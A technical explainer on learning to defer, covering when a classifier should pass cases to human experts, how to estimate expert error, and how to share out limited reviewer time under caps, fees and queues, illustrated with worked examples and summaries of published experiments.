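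In the four-group example, the order by p is D, C, B, A. The order by p − q is D, B, A, C. Only group C is out of place, but that is enough to separate the two deferral curves:

| Deferral rate | Lowest p first | Accuracy | Lowest p − q first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 73.25% | none | 73.25% |
| 25% | D | 80.75% | D | 80.75% |
| 50% | D, C | 78.25% | D, B | 83.25% |
| 75% | D, C, B | 80.75% | D, B, A | 82.50% |
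| 100% | all | 80.00% | all | 80.00% |

No threshold gives more than 80.75% accuracy. As the threshold rises, accuracy goes up, down and up again. But a team that could defer only a quarter of the cases would lose nothing by ignoring the expert's accuracy. Ignoring it also loses nothing at a single fixed fee whenever every case worth deferring has a lower p than every case worth keeping. The stricter condition on all pairs guarantees the best result at every fee and deferral rate.

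An expert with constant accuracy meets the condition, and so does one who finds the classifier's hard cases somewhat hard. For example, if q = 0.5 + 0.5p, the expert is 80% likely to be right where the classifier is 60% likely to be, and 95% likely where the classifier is at 90%. The expert's lead shrinks from 20 points to 5 as p rises, so the cases where the classifier is least confident are still the best ones to defer. But the condition also requires that cases with the same p have the same q. A doctor who is excellent at one disease and poor at another does not meet it if the classifier is equally unsure about both.

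### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

The 2023 paper identified three situations where the condition fails and tested each with pairs of image classifiers, using the larger network in each pair as the expert.

The first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The small network was trained on all the classes, and the expert on all the pictures from the 119 dog classes plus a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, the expert was a generalist, and taking its confidence into account brought little gain over a threshold on the small network's confidence alone. When the share was 4% or 2%, the expert was a dog specialist. The threshold then sent it pictures of other things that were hard for the small network, and the comparison did significantly better by deferring dog pictures.

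That comparison used the expert's confidence directly, so the expert had to run on every picture, which defeats the purpose of deferral. A further test used a small network as the rejector, trained to predict how the expert would compare from only the first classifier's output probabilities. It still beat the threshold in the specialist setting, especially at low deferral rates.

The second situation is label noise. If some cases have random labels, the classifier and the expert are both right only at chance level on them. The classifier's confidence is low on these cases, so the threshold defers them first, even though the expert does no better. The experiment used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and gave random training labels to 0, 10 or 25 of the classes. With noisy classes present, the learned rules were more accurate than the threshold over a large range of deferral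 rates, because they could learn not to defer cases where the expert couldn't help.

The third is distribution shift, where the data a system sees in use differ from its training data. Both networks trained on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images and the others only 50, and the test set had equal numbers of each class. Learning about the expert brought little or no gain when the training classes were balanced, but the gain became clearer as the number of rare classes grew. The larger network performed better on rare classes, and one of the learned rules accordingly deferred them.

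These results come from image classifiers of modest size, and the paper reports them as curves, so they are a better guide to where thresholds fail than to how much performance a current system would lose. Soen and colleagues still cite specialised experts and distribution shift as the cases where simple score-based rules fail.

The same paper describes when modelling the expert is not worth the effort. If the expert's probabilities are already the true ones, the classifier is already trying to estimate the expert's confidence, and a second model is unlikely to estimate it better without new data. If the expert's errors follow no pattern that the model can detect, the comparison reduces to a threshold on the classifier's confidence. A learned rule can also overfit. In the dog experiment with 8% of the other pictures, a network with only 64 and 16 units in its two hidden layers fitted its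 training set closely but failed on new images.

### Biased and inconsistent experts

Madras and colleagues object to rejection on grounds of fairness, as well as for the accuracy lost in their melanoma example. Suppose a judge decides bail with the help of a risk score, and the model is unsure about a group of defendants against whom the judge is biased. Passing those cases to the judge can improve the model's own results while harming the defendants.

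They compared deferral with rejection using simulated decision-makers on two datasets. The task on COMPAS, a set of criminal records, was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, and the task on a set of health records was to predict an index of serious illness. Each simulated decision-maker was a network with information that the model lacked. To make an inconsistent one, they flipped 30% of its answers for one subgroup (younger people in COMPAS and men in the health data), which left it less accurate overall than the model.

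With the inconsistent decision-maker on COMPAS, the model that learned to defer was more accurate than the rejecting model at every deferral rate. Roughly the first 40% of the cases it deferred improved the system's accuracy, whereas the first 10% of the rejecting model's deferrals were hardly better choices than the last 10%. The best deferring systems also beat both the model and the decision-maker working alone, because they deferred more cases from the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable and fewer from the one where it was unreliable. The most accurate of these systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst-served subgroup.

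In another test, the decision-maker was deliberately unfair, with error rates that differed widely between two groups. The deferring model could offset this by deferring at different rates for the two groups and by deferring less overall, but only with a fairness penalty in its training objective. The confidence-comparison rule alone counts only errors, so it will send cases from a badly treated group to a biased expert whenever the expert is more accurate on them than the model.

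The simulations favour learning to defer in one respect, because the noise fell on a subgroup defined by age or sex, which the model could see. Real experts' weaknesses may be much harder to locate. The extra information in COMPAS was also unusual, since the decision-maker learned whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer. A third test, with a highly accurate decision-maker, supports simpler methods, because fixed cut-offs on the model's score did about as well as a network that could examine each case. Madras and colleagues tuned those cut-offs on the decision-maker's answers but applied the same ones to every case.

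Leitão and colleagues argue for thresholds on practical grounds. In their example of online payment fraud, a model handles thousands of purchases a day and analysts review perhaps 5% of them. Deferring the cases where the model is least confident improves performance substantially and needs no data on the analysts. Collecting an analyst's answer on every training case would take far more reviewing than the job requires.

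A threshold already in use also limits the data available for replacing it, because the analysts' records cover only the purchases the model was unsure about. The comparison might defer some of the others, as with group B. Madras and colleagues suggest that the answers need not come from the person who will receive the cases. Decision-makers tend to share habits, so a team could pool answers from many people, and a model of a typical expert might carry over to a new one. That depends on how much the experts differ, which a team can find out only by collecting some answers from each.

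## Building the model that predicts expert error

Once a team has marked an expert's past answers 1 for right and 0 for wrong, it can train the expert-error predictor by ordinary supervised learning. The model takes a photograph and outputs a number s between 0 and 1, which serves as q(x). The usual training loss is −log s for a photograph the expert got right and −log(1 − s) for one the expert got wrong.

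Minimizing the log loss on these 0s and 1s trains the model to estimate the probability that the doctor is right. Consider a group of photographs that all get the same output s because the model cannot distinguish them. If the doctor is right on a fraction q of them, their average loss is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest at s = q. A model trained on few of the doctor's answers only approximates q, so a team usually has to recalibrate the output before comparing it with p(x).

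The model can take the raw photograph or the classifier's internal features as input. In their 2019 triage study, Raghu and colleagues ran each photograph through the diagnostic network and kept the embedding, the list of numbers in the layer just before the grade scores. A small second network learned to predict its marks from the embedding. The diagnostic network had already learned to find signs of disease from a large collection, so the scarcer marks were needed only to train the small network.

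Mozannar and Sontag point out that deferral depends only on whether the expert errs, not on which answer the expert gives, so the predictor's task is a yes-or-no classification however many labels there are. With 100 classes, a model of the expert's answers estimates 99 free probabilities per case, while a model of the expert's errors estimates one.

Predicting the expert's answer is also not enough to determine q, the probability that the expert is right. Suppose there are two labels, the expert picks the first on 60% of a certain kind of photograph, and the first is correct on 70% of them. If the expert's choices are unrelated to the truth, q is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. But the same percentages are compatible with an expert whose private information makes them right 90% of the time, or with one who is misled and right only 30% of the time. The marks distinguish these cases because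 they record whether each answer was correct. They don't record the kind of mistake, so in a task like fraud screening a team needs either a separate estimate for each kind or the cost-weighted training that Alves and colleagues use.

### Error, disagreement or stated confidence

Marking the expert's errors requires a trusted label for every photograph. Disagreement among several experts is an easier target to obtain, and Raghu and colleagues used it for the triage study. They took photographs with at least two grades, split each photograph's grades into two halves, and reduced each half to one verdict, "refer" or "do not refer". If the two verdicts differed, they marked the photograph as one where doctors are likely to err.

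Four invented photographs, each read by ten doctors, show where this goes wrong. The disagreement column gives the chance that two readings drawn at random from the ten, with replacement, differ.

| Photograph | Correct answer | Doctors who say "refer" | Disagreement | Chance that a doctor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | refer | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| F | refer | 9 of 10 | 18% | 10% |
| G | refer | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
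| H | refer | 0 of 10 | 0% | 100% |

A disagreement model gives E and H the same score, although every doctor is right about E and wrong about H. A rejector that used 1 minus disagreement as q(x) would set q(H) to 1 and send H to a doctor.

The problem is milder for photograph F. If each doctor errs independently with probability e, two of them disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%. The rejector would then use q = 0.82 when the true value is 0.90, and would leave the case to a classifier that is right 85% of the time. To correct this, we can compute e from the disagreement rate d as e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2. The correction assumes that doctors are right more often than not, so it doesn't work for photograph H.

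Shared mistakes like H are a concern in eye screening. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) had to allow for individual doctors' known tendency to grade retinopathy too low. When most doctors miss the same early signs, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Another target is the expert's stated confidence. A doctor could write "80% sure" next to each answer, and a model could learn to predict that figure from the photograph. This takes one doctor and no trusted label, and it grades cases more finely than a 0 or a 1. But it measures how sure the doctor feels, and all ten doctors may feel sure about H. The rejector also has to decide before the doctor answers, so it needs a prediction of the figure. If the expert is a larger model, it can provide a confidence with each answer without extra work, though a team would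 still have to check that confidence against trusted labels.

Of these targets, only error against a trusted label matches the definition of q(x). When trusted labels are scarce, a reasonable compromise is to train on plentiful disagreement marks and use the trusted labels to test whether the model's output tracks real errors.

### Direct Uncertainty Prediction

The 2018 paper did this, though its purpose was to find patients who need a second opinion because doctors will disagree about them. An obvious method is to train a classifier on the doctors' grades and measure the spread of its output. If it gives grade 1 and grade 2 a probability of 0.5 each, the doctors will probably disagree. Raghu and colleagues call this uncertainty via classification. In their alternative, direct uncertainty prediction, they compute a disagreement score for each training photograph from its grades and train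 a model to predict that score directly from the photograph.

The two methods can differ because doctors know more than the photograph shows, such as the patient's age, history and symptoms. For example, two equally common kinds of patient might have photographs that look identical. Knowing the history, every doctor refers the first kind and no doctor refers the second, so the doctors never disagree. A classifier that sees only the photograph gives "refer" a probability of 0.5, which implies that two doctors will disagree half the time. The direct method predicts a disagreement rate of 0, because it averages the rates for the two kinds of patient and both are 0.

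The general result uses the disagreement score U, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared grade probabilities. Among patients whose photographs look the same, the direct method estimates the average of U, while the classifier method averages the grade probabilities and then computes U. U is concave, meaning that mixing two distributions gives at least as much spread as the average of their spreads. By Jensen's inequality, the classifier method therefore overestimates disagreement whenever hidden information affects the grades. The excess is the variance of each grade's probability across those patients, summed over the grades. In the example, the probability of "refer" is either 1 or 0, with a variance of 0.25. "Do not refer" has the same variance, so the excess is 0.5.

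In three simulations that hid part of the data from the model, the direct method's AUROC was 5.5 to 9.2 points higher. The direct method also scored higher on blurred pictures with simulated label noise, with 88.0% against 75.8% on house numbers and 85.3% against 79.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. These tests hid no data from the model, so the theorem does not explain that gain.

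The main test used retinal photographs, typically with one to three grades each. Only photographs with more than one grade can show disagreement, and there were too few to train a large network. The direct models were therefore small networks, with two hidden layers of 300 units, that took the diagnostic network's embedding as input. To make the comparison fairer, Raghu and colleagues built an improved version of the classifier method that used the same embedding and added calibration.

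| Method | AUROC, doctors disagree | AUROC, majority grade is wrong | Rank correlation with share of doctors who are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of classifier output, basic | 73.4% | 78.5% | 0.643 |
| Spread of classifier output, improved | 76.6% | 79.0% | 0.649 |
| Direct prediction of disagreement | 78.1% | 81.0% | 0.676 |

The direct method performed best in every comparison, but it led the improved classifier method by only 1.5 points on disagreement and 2 points on wrong majority grades. The lead was wider, 74.8% against 70.6%, when the target was the variance of the grades, which gives more weight to large differences.

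The last two columns matter most for deferral because they use the adjudicated grades, which none of the models had trained on. The share of doctors who are wrong about a photograph is 1 − q(x), and a model trained only on disagreement ranked photographs by this share fairly well, about as well as one could by collecting five doctors' grades and comparing them with the adjudicated grade. The classifier method matched about four doctors' grades. The comparison with p(x) also needs the level of q(x), which cannot be read from a ranking alone.

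Some of the design choices apply to any expert-error predictor. The small network's AUROC on disagreement fell from 78.1% to 75.9% when its input was the diagnostic network's final grade scores instead of the embedding, so the last layer had discarded information about where doctors struggle. Raghu and colleagues also got poor results when they predicted the raw disagreement score as a number, and better results when they split it into "high" and "low".

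### Few answers and rare errors

Expert answers are scarce, and few of them are errors. Mou and colleagues report that people are right 94.9% of the time in CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 pictures, so 1,000 answers would contain about 51 errors spread over ten classes. Mozannar and Sontag report that the average annotator is 91.0% accurate on cats and 97.8% on horses. With 100 answers for each animal, a predictor would learn from about nine errors on cats and two on horses, and the 6.8-point gap in accuracy would be only about twice its standard error.

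Rare errors also make plain accuracy a poor measure, since a predictor that always says "the expert is right" scores 95% here without identifying a single error. AUROC doesn't have this flaw. In the second-opinion study, Raghu and colleagues set their cut-off for "high disagreement" low enough that more than 20% of photographs counted. Another common remedy for rare errors is to count each one several times in training, but this shifts the predicted probabilities. If errors count ten times, a case with q = 0.95 gets a prediction of 0.95 / (0.95 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.66. Multiplying the odds by ten restores the right value. Without this correction, a team will defer far too little.

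If the expert has answered only some of the cases, a team can fill in the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag train the expert-error predictor on the answered cases, use it to label the rest, and then train the deferral system on all of them. The predicted labels add no new information about the expert. They let a larger model train on more images, but they also pass on the predictor's mistakes. The probabilistic method of Nguyen and colleagues estimates the missing answers from the current model, refits the model to them, and repeats. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) identifies this method as a form of expectation-maximisation.

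When several experts are available, *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method for choosing which one to query for each training case, and with what probability. The method queries at most one expert per case and reaches accuracy comparable to querying them all. With ten experts, it would need at most a tenth of the answers.

Adding more answers of the same kind may stop helping early. In the second-opinion study, performance stayed roughly constant once the models had 30% of the training photographs.

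### New experts

A doctor who joins the clinic has no record, and the simplest solution is to use a model of the typical doctor until the new doctor has one. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, improve on this with a handful of the new expert's answers, which their system condenses into an embedding that describes the expert. The system uses these embeddings during training to generate artificial answers for cases an expert never saw, and once it is running to adapt to new experts. On three datasets, a model trained on the artificial answers quickly approached the performance of one with full information.

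*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) takes 20 labels per class from each annotator in the training data and clusters the annotators by their patterns of mistakes. A new user labels a few images from each class, and the system assigns the user to the closest cluster. Each cluster has a table T(c, n), which gives the chance that its members answer n when the true class is c.

The method goes on to combine the person's answer with the model's, so it isn't deferral, but the table would also serve as an expert-error predictor. If η_c(x) is the probability that the true class is c,

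q(x) = the sum over classes c of η_c(x) · T(c, c).

For a picture that is 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a dog, a user type that gets 90% of cats and 60% of dogs right has q = 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81. The calculation assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the class, so a hard picture of a cat gets the same estimate as an easy one.

To predict the errors of individual experts rather than the typical one, Montreuil and colleagues, in their work on correcting experts' forecasts, combine a model fitted to all experts with a separate model for each expert. A new expert starts with equal weight on the two models, and after every answer, weight shifts towards whichever predicted better. The shared model helps with the first cases, and an unusual expert soon gets estimates based mostly on their own model. These models predict the size of a forecast's error, but the same mixing would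 work for q(x).

### Answers seen only on deferred cases

A running system collects the expert's answers only on deferred cases, so underestimates of q(x) last much longer than overestimates. If q(x) is too high for some kind of photograph, the system defers those photographs, and the doctor's mistakes on them bring the estimate down. If q(x) is too low, the classifier keeps the photographs and no answers arrive to correct the estimate. Montreuil and colleagues describe this problem in their own system, where a useful expert's cost can look too high early on because the system hasn't yet learned to correct the expert's answers. They address it with a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the router consult an expert whenever the expert's cost could still plausibly turn out to be low. The bonus shrinks as evidence accumulates.

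In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the system sometimes chooses at random. On case number t, it picks uniformly from all its options with probability t^(−1/3), capped at one half. This probability is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth. Because some outcomes are rarely observed, the system divides each observation by the probability of the choice that produced it, a technique called importance weighting. For example, a screening system with two possible answers and one doctor has three options. At the thousandth case, it would send a photograph it would otherwise classify itself to the doctor with probability 0.10 / 3, or one time in 30. Each such result would get a weight of 30, which makes the estimates correct on average but noisy.

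Excess loss is measured against the best fixed linear rule chosen in hindsight. Under certain assumptions about the loss and the model, the total excess over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average excess per case shrinks towards zero. If one choice is almost always clearly best, the total grows no faster than √T.

The test with the most changing conditions used 100,000 news stories in four categories and three simulated experts, who came and went. Each expert was perfect on two categories and guessed on the other two, and these specialities changed. The first expert, for example, moved from categories 1 and 2 to 3 and 4. The system kept finding experts who did well on the stories it sent them, and its own accuracy rose over the stream. The exploration schedule and update rule differed from those in the proofs, so the experiment does not test the guarantee directly.

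A clinic could hardly use the scheme as it stands, because "everything it could do" includes giving a diagnosis at random. The clinic could instead send a doctor a small random sample of the photographs the classifier keeps, which takes some of the doctor's time but doesn't give any patient a random diagnosis.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

An expert's record can also go out of date within a single shift. Mou and colleagues track the expert with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. Its inputs for each case are the image features and whether the expert's last observed answer was right. If the system didn't defer the previous case, the network uses the last observed result again. A simpler version learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session. Both versions train the classifier and the deferral score together, but a separately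 trained predictor of q(x) could take the same inputs.

For their main experiment, Mou and colleagues picked three annotators with strong drift from the 2,571 in CIFAR-10H. They traced each one's accuracy over a session and simulated an expert who followed that curve over 50 images. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Annotator's pattern | Ignoring time | One score per position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback |
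|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then collapses | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| Brief collapse, then recovers | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| Improves, then declines | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Allowing for time adds between 0.9 and 3.5 points. Feedback on the expert's answers adds at most 0.36 of that, so nearly all of the gain comes from learning the curve in advance. Feedback is more useful when the expert departs from the curve, contributing up to 0.58 points during a temporary 15-point drop that was absent from training.

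Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers, and the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers. The training curves came from the same 200 answers, so the replay is not an independent check. A clinic would have to learn a doctor's pattern on some days and apply it on others.

Drift changes a deferral decision only if it moves q(x) from one side of p(x) to the other. A doctor whose accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on cases where the classifier is 80% accurate should still get them. For their chest X-ray experiment, Mou and colleagues took the pattern of drift over a working week from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents and scaled it to the accuracy range of real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it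 until the simulated accuracy ran from about 50% to 100%. With this exaggerated drift, the recurrent network raised the system's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 in one group of residents and from 0.774 to 0.806 in another. On hate-speech detection, with invented accuracy curves that each crossed the classifier's accuracy at least once, it gained 0.9 to 1.4 points.

These simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard cases at any given moment, whereas real fatigue may reduce accuracy mostly on hard cases. Like any system that learns only from deferred cases, this one can't detect that a doctor has recovered after a break if it stopped deferring when the doctor's accuracy fell. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

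## Sharing out limited expert time

With good estimates of p(x) and q(x), a clinic can identify which photographs would benefit from a doctor, but its doctors can read only so many in a day. Raghu and colleagues (2019) included that limit in the problem. They also dropped the assumption that every deferred case gets exactly one reading. If the network handles most of the photographs, the doctors have time to read each of the others more than once.

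### The allocation problem

Let k be the number of units of expert effort spent on a case. A unit can be one doctor's reading or a fixed amount of a doctor's time. Write g(x) for the classifier's expected error on case x, and f(x, k) for the experts' expected error after k units of effort. In the notation used so far, g(x) = 1 − p(x) and f(x, 1) = 1 − q(x). The planner chooses a set S of cases that get no human effort, leaves the remaining set T to the experts, and decides how much effort k_x to spend on each case in T. The aim is to

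minimise Σ_{x in S} g(x) + Σ_{x in T} f(x, k_x), subject to Σ_{x in T} k_x ≤ B,

where B is the total budget of expert effort.

An exact solution would require knowing f for every case and level of effort. Raghu and colleagues simplify the problem by giving every case in T the same effort. Suppose there are N cases, the budget is B = cN, and the classifier handles a share α of the cases (the coverage). Each remaining case then gets c/(1 − α) units of effort.

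Now start from full automation, where the total error is the sum of g(x) over all cases. Handing the set T to the experts changes this total by the sum over T of f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x). For a given α the size of T is fixed, so the best T contains the cases where this difference is smallest. Raghu and colleagues call the difference the *triage score*:

τ_α(x) = f(x, c/(1 − α)) − g(x).

The planner picks a value of α, ranks the cases by triage score, automates the αN cases with the highest scores, and spreads the budget evenly over the rest. The planner then repeats this for other values of α and keeps the one with the lowest total error. With one unit of effort per case, the triage score is p(x) − q(x), the same gap that the confidence-comparison rule uses. At other levels of effort the gap changes, which can change the decision.

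### More readers for fewer cases

If the budget allows an average of one expert reading per case and the network handles two thirds of the cases, each remaining case can have three readers. If each reader is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

This can make deferral worthwhile where a single reader would not. Take three equally common groups of cases, with invented accuracies:

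| Group | Classifier | One reader | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 95% | 99.3% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 89.6% |
| C | 70% | 60% | 64.8% |

The classifier beats a single reader in every group, so a one-reader comparison would automate everything. Three readers beat the classifier on group B by 4.6 points. Searching over α gives:

| Share automated | Readings per remaining case | Cases left to the readers | Accuracy |
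|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | all | 78.3% |
| 33% | 1.5 on average | A and B | 81.7% |
| 67% | 3 | B | 85.9% |
| 80% | 5 | 60% of B | 86.2% |
| 100% | none | none | 84.3% |

The extra readings in the second row don't improve accuracy, because two readers who settle disagreements by tossing a coin are exactly as accurate as one. Five readers on part of group B do slightly better than three readers on all of it.

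Correlated errors shrink these gains. Suppose each reader is right on 95% of three quarters of the cases and on 35% of the rest, where some feature of the image misleads most doctors. Each reader's overall accuracy is still 80%. If the readers judge separately, the majority is right on 99.3% of the easy cases and 28.2% of the misleading ones, or 81.5% overall instead of 89.6%. If all readers always gave the same answer, the majority would be right 80% of the time, the same as one reader.

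On the misleading cases, adding readers lowers accuracy, from 35% with one reader to 28% with three. Deferral may select a larger share of these cases, because cases that are hard for the classifier are often hard for doctors too.

### The retinopathy experiment

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the retina. They took Inception-v3, an image network already trained on everyday pictures, and trained it further on photographs graded by doctors. They set its cut-off so that it referred as many patients as the doctors did by majority vote, which kept demand for specialist appointments the same.

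Two small auxiliary networks then used the diagnostic network's embedding to estimate whether the doctors and the classifier, respectively, would err. The first learned from the disagreement marks described in the previous section, which miss mistakes that all doctors share. The second learned to predict whether the diagnostic network's verdict matched the doctors'. The triage score was the difference between the two auxiliary networks' outputs. It did not vary with α, so the experiment ranked the photographs the same way whether a remaining case would get one reading or several.

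The test used the small set of photographs with adjudicated grades. No doctor worked alongside the network, so Raghu and colleagues simulated the doctors' share of the work by drawing recorded grades at random, with a budget of one, two or three per photograph, and taking the majority. When the budget did not divide evenly, the hardest cases got the spare grades.

As a benchmark, they also ranked the photographs by the true difference between the network's and the doctors' error probabilities. They took the doctors' error probabilities from the recorded grades. The network makes only one decision per photograph, so they varied its cut-off over 2,000 rounds to get an error probability. In each round, they drew one doctor's grade per photograph, counted the referrals, and had the network refer the same number from the top of its ranking. The network's error probability on a photograph was the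 share of rounds in which its decision was wrong. It was higher than the doctors' on about 5% of the photographs.

The doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and full automation reduced it to 4%. Automating only some of the photographs and reallocating the doctors' effort reduced it further, to about 3.5%. Raghu and colleagues attribute the 3.5% to "optimal triage" without saying whether it comes from the predicted ranking or the true one. Both rankings beat full automation, and the true one was significantly better than the predicted one. If the 3.5% comes from the true ranking, the predicted ranking from the two auxiliary networks had an error rate between 3.5% and 4%. A clinic could not use the true ranking, because it requires an adjudicated grade for every photograph. The search over α also used the test photographs, so the best result is probably a little optimistic.

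An even simpler score, m(x)(1 − m(x)), also beat both the doctors and full automation. Here m(x) is the network's probability that the patient needs a referral, so the score is largest when m(x) is 0.5. The two auxiliary networks gained more, but the comparison does not show how much modelling the doctors helped, because one of the networks also estimated the classifier's own errors better.

A planner may consider a machine's mistake worse than a doctor's. Raghu and colleagues represent this by multiplying the classifier's errors in the objective by a factor λ. Even a large λ has no effect on cases where the classifier makes no mistakes, so it need not send every case to doctors. Ranking by m(x)(1 − m(x)) found an error-free subset containing 35% of the photographs, and ranking by the two predictors found one containing 44%, averaged over three training runs. Even if the network made no errors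 on a subset of 1,000 photographs, its true error rate on such cases could be as high as about 0.3%.

A second dataset gave weaker results. It had no adjudicated grades, so half of each photograph's grades served as the correct answer, and the network's error rate rose to 10%. Combining the doctors and the network still beat either alone, and the doctors were more reliable on about 10% of the photographs. But the error-free subsets were smaller, and using plain uncertainty gave a slightly larger one than using the two predictors. In one of the three training runs, the predictors had ranked two of the network's errors among the safest photographs.

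These figures describe a network from 2019 and do not show how current systems compare with eye doctors. The argument for reallocating effort does not depend on them.

### A cap instead of a fee

When each deferred case gets one reading, the earlier result applies, so every cap on the deferral rate has a matching fee. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved this for any fixed classifier in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. The matching fee is zero if the cap is too loose to limit deferrals. Otherwise, it is the fee that makes the deferral rate equal the cap.

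The fee and the cap respond differently when the mix of cases changes. In the four-group example, a fee of 0.15 sends group D, normally 25% of cases, to the expert. Suppose group D grows to 40% one week and the other groups shrink to 20% each. With the fee, the system still defers all of D, so the expert's workload rises by 60%. With a cap of 25%, the expert takes only five eighths of D, and the implied fee rises to 0.30, the expert's lead on that group.

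Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study fixed shares, where each participant, human or model, must receive a set percentage of the cases. The best policy subtracts a set amount for each participant from that participant's expected accuracy and assigns the case to the one with the highest result. With one classifier and one expert, this is the same as ranking cases by q(x) − p(x) and giving the expert the top cases until the expert's share is full. Unlike a cap, a fixed share can force the expert to take cases that the classifier is more likely to get right. In the four-group example, a fixed share of 75% sends group A to the expert as well as B and D, for an accuracy of 82.5%. A cap of 75% would leave A with the classifier, for 83.25%.

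The right penalties aren't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate them as cases arrive. Each participant has a tally that rises by one with every case they receive and falls by their target share in every round, but never below zero. The system sends each case to the participant whose estimated accuracy, minus a multiple of their tally, is highest. Wu and colleagues set the multiple to 0.5, so an expert with a 25% target who has just received a first case faces a penalty of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is enough to rule them out for almost any case in the next round. The penalty then shrinks as the tally falls.

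In tests on image, table and text classification, the method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares at every capacity tried. Random assignment is a weak baseline. In one experiment, two classifiers trained on medical images from different hospitals split the images from a third hospital equally. The error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a policy that had no capacity limits and had learned from all the test data in advance.

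Ranking is easier when the system can look at several cases together. Wu and colleagues found modest but consistent gains from assigning cases in batches of 100 on a bank marketing dataset. Very large batches did worse because the system learned about its participants too slowly. Waiting to fill a batch also delays its decisions. In practice, people's working hours often determine the length of a batch. Alves and colleagues write the workload limits as a table with a row for each batch, such as a day, and a column for each expert, because a workload that balances over a month can still overload someone on a given day.

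### Queues

A cap on the deferral rate doesn't account for waiting. When deferred cases arrive faster than the experts can clear them, each new one delays those behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat human review as a queue and derive the cost of adding a case to it. Let V(n) be the expected future cost when n cases are in the queue. Deferring another case costs the reviewer's fee plus V(n + 1) − V(n), the increase in expected future cost from lengthening the queue by one. The system should defer only if automating the case has a higher expected cost than this total. They prove that the increase never gets smaller as the queue lengthens, so a case worth deferring when the queue is short may not be worth deferring when it is long. Wang and Rachev group the 2019 study with work that charges a fixed fee per query, but its constraint was a budget, though it did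 ignore the order in which cases arrive.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to a language model that can defer questions to experts. The system receives only a confidence level for each answer, such as how many of 20 sampled answers agree, and uses completed reviews to estimate the model's accuracy at each level. In one simulation, the penalty was 2 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.1 per round for each question in the queue. The system deferred a question when its estimate of the model's accuracy was below a cut-off. The table shows how the policy changed with the expert's speed.

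| Chance that the expert finishes a review in a round | Average cut-off | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.6% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.8 | 76.3% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 87.5% | 99.4% |

In the last row the queue is always empty, so only the review fee matters. The cut-off is therefore 1 − 0.25/2 = 87.5%. With a slow expert, the system has to accept some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

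Algorithms that ignore the expert's queue can do much worse than those that account for it. On medical exam questions with an expert who finished a review in one round out of five, these algorithms kept the queue full in 41% to 56% of rounds. Their regret, meaning their excess loss over the best possible policy, was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware algorithm. With an expert who cleared every question immediately, the two kinds of algorithm did equally well.

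Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, as do Wang and Rachev, so neither model has to include q(x). Adding it is simple if the expert's accuracy doesn't depend on the queue. The system would defer when the loss from a mistake times q(x) − p(x) exceeds the current penalty for joining the queue. This is the confidence-comparison rule with an added penalty that changes with the backlog.

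No choice of threshold can fix a shortage of experts. Wang and Rachev consider an organisation whose safety rules require human review of every case above some level of risk. If those cases arrive faster on average than the reviewers can clear them, either the backlog grows without limit or the organisation breaks its own rules. For example, if reviewers can clear six cases a minute but receive seven, 480 cases are waiting after an eight-hour shift. The organisation must hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases. The danger is greatest when the classifier becomes less reliable, because more cases then need review.

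In their simulation, a policy that adjusted to both the queue and the classifier's reliability had 55% lower costs than a fixed threshold, but the fixed threshold was a poor one. It left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 cases in the queue, and had a severe error rate of 40.85%. Adjusting to both reduced costs by only 3.5% compared with adjusting to the queue alone, although it lowered the severe error rate from 4.65% to 2.54%.

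The experts' workload also depends on how hard the automated system tries. In the customer service model of Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, a chatbot attempts every request first, and the ones it fails to resolve join a queue for a human agent. Spending more on the chatbot raises its success rate and shortens the queue. The system has to decide how much to spend on each request and which type of request the agent should work on next. The agent can keep up only if

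Σ_k λ_k (1 − p_k) / μ_k ≤ 1,

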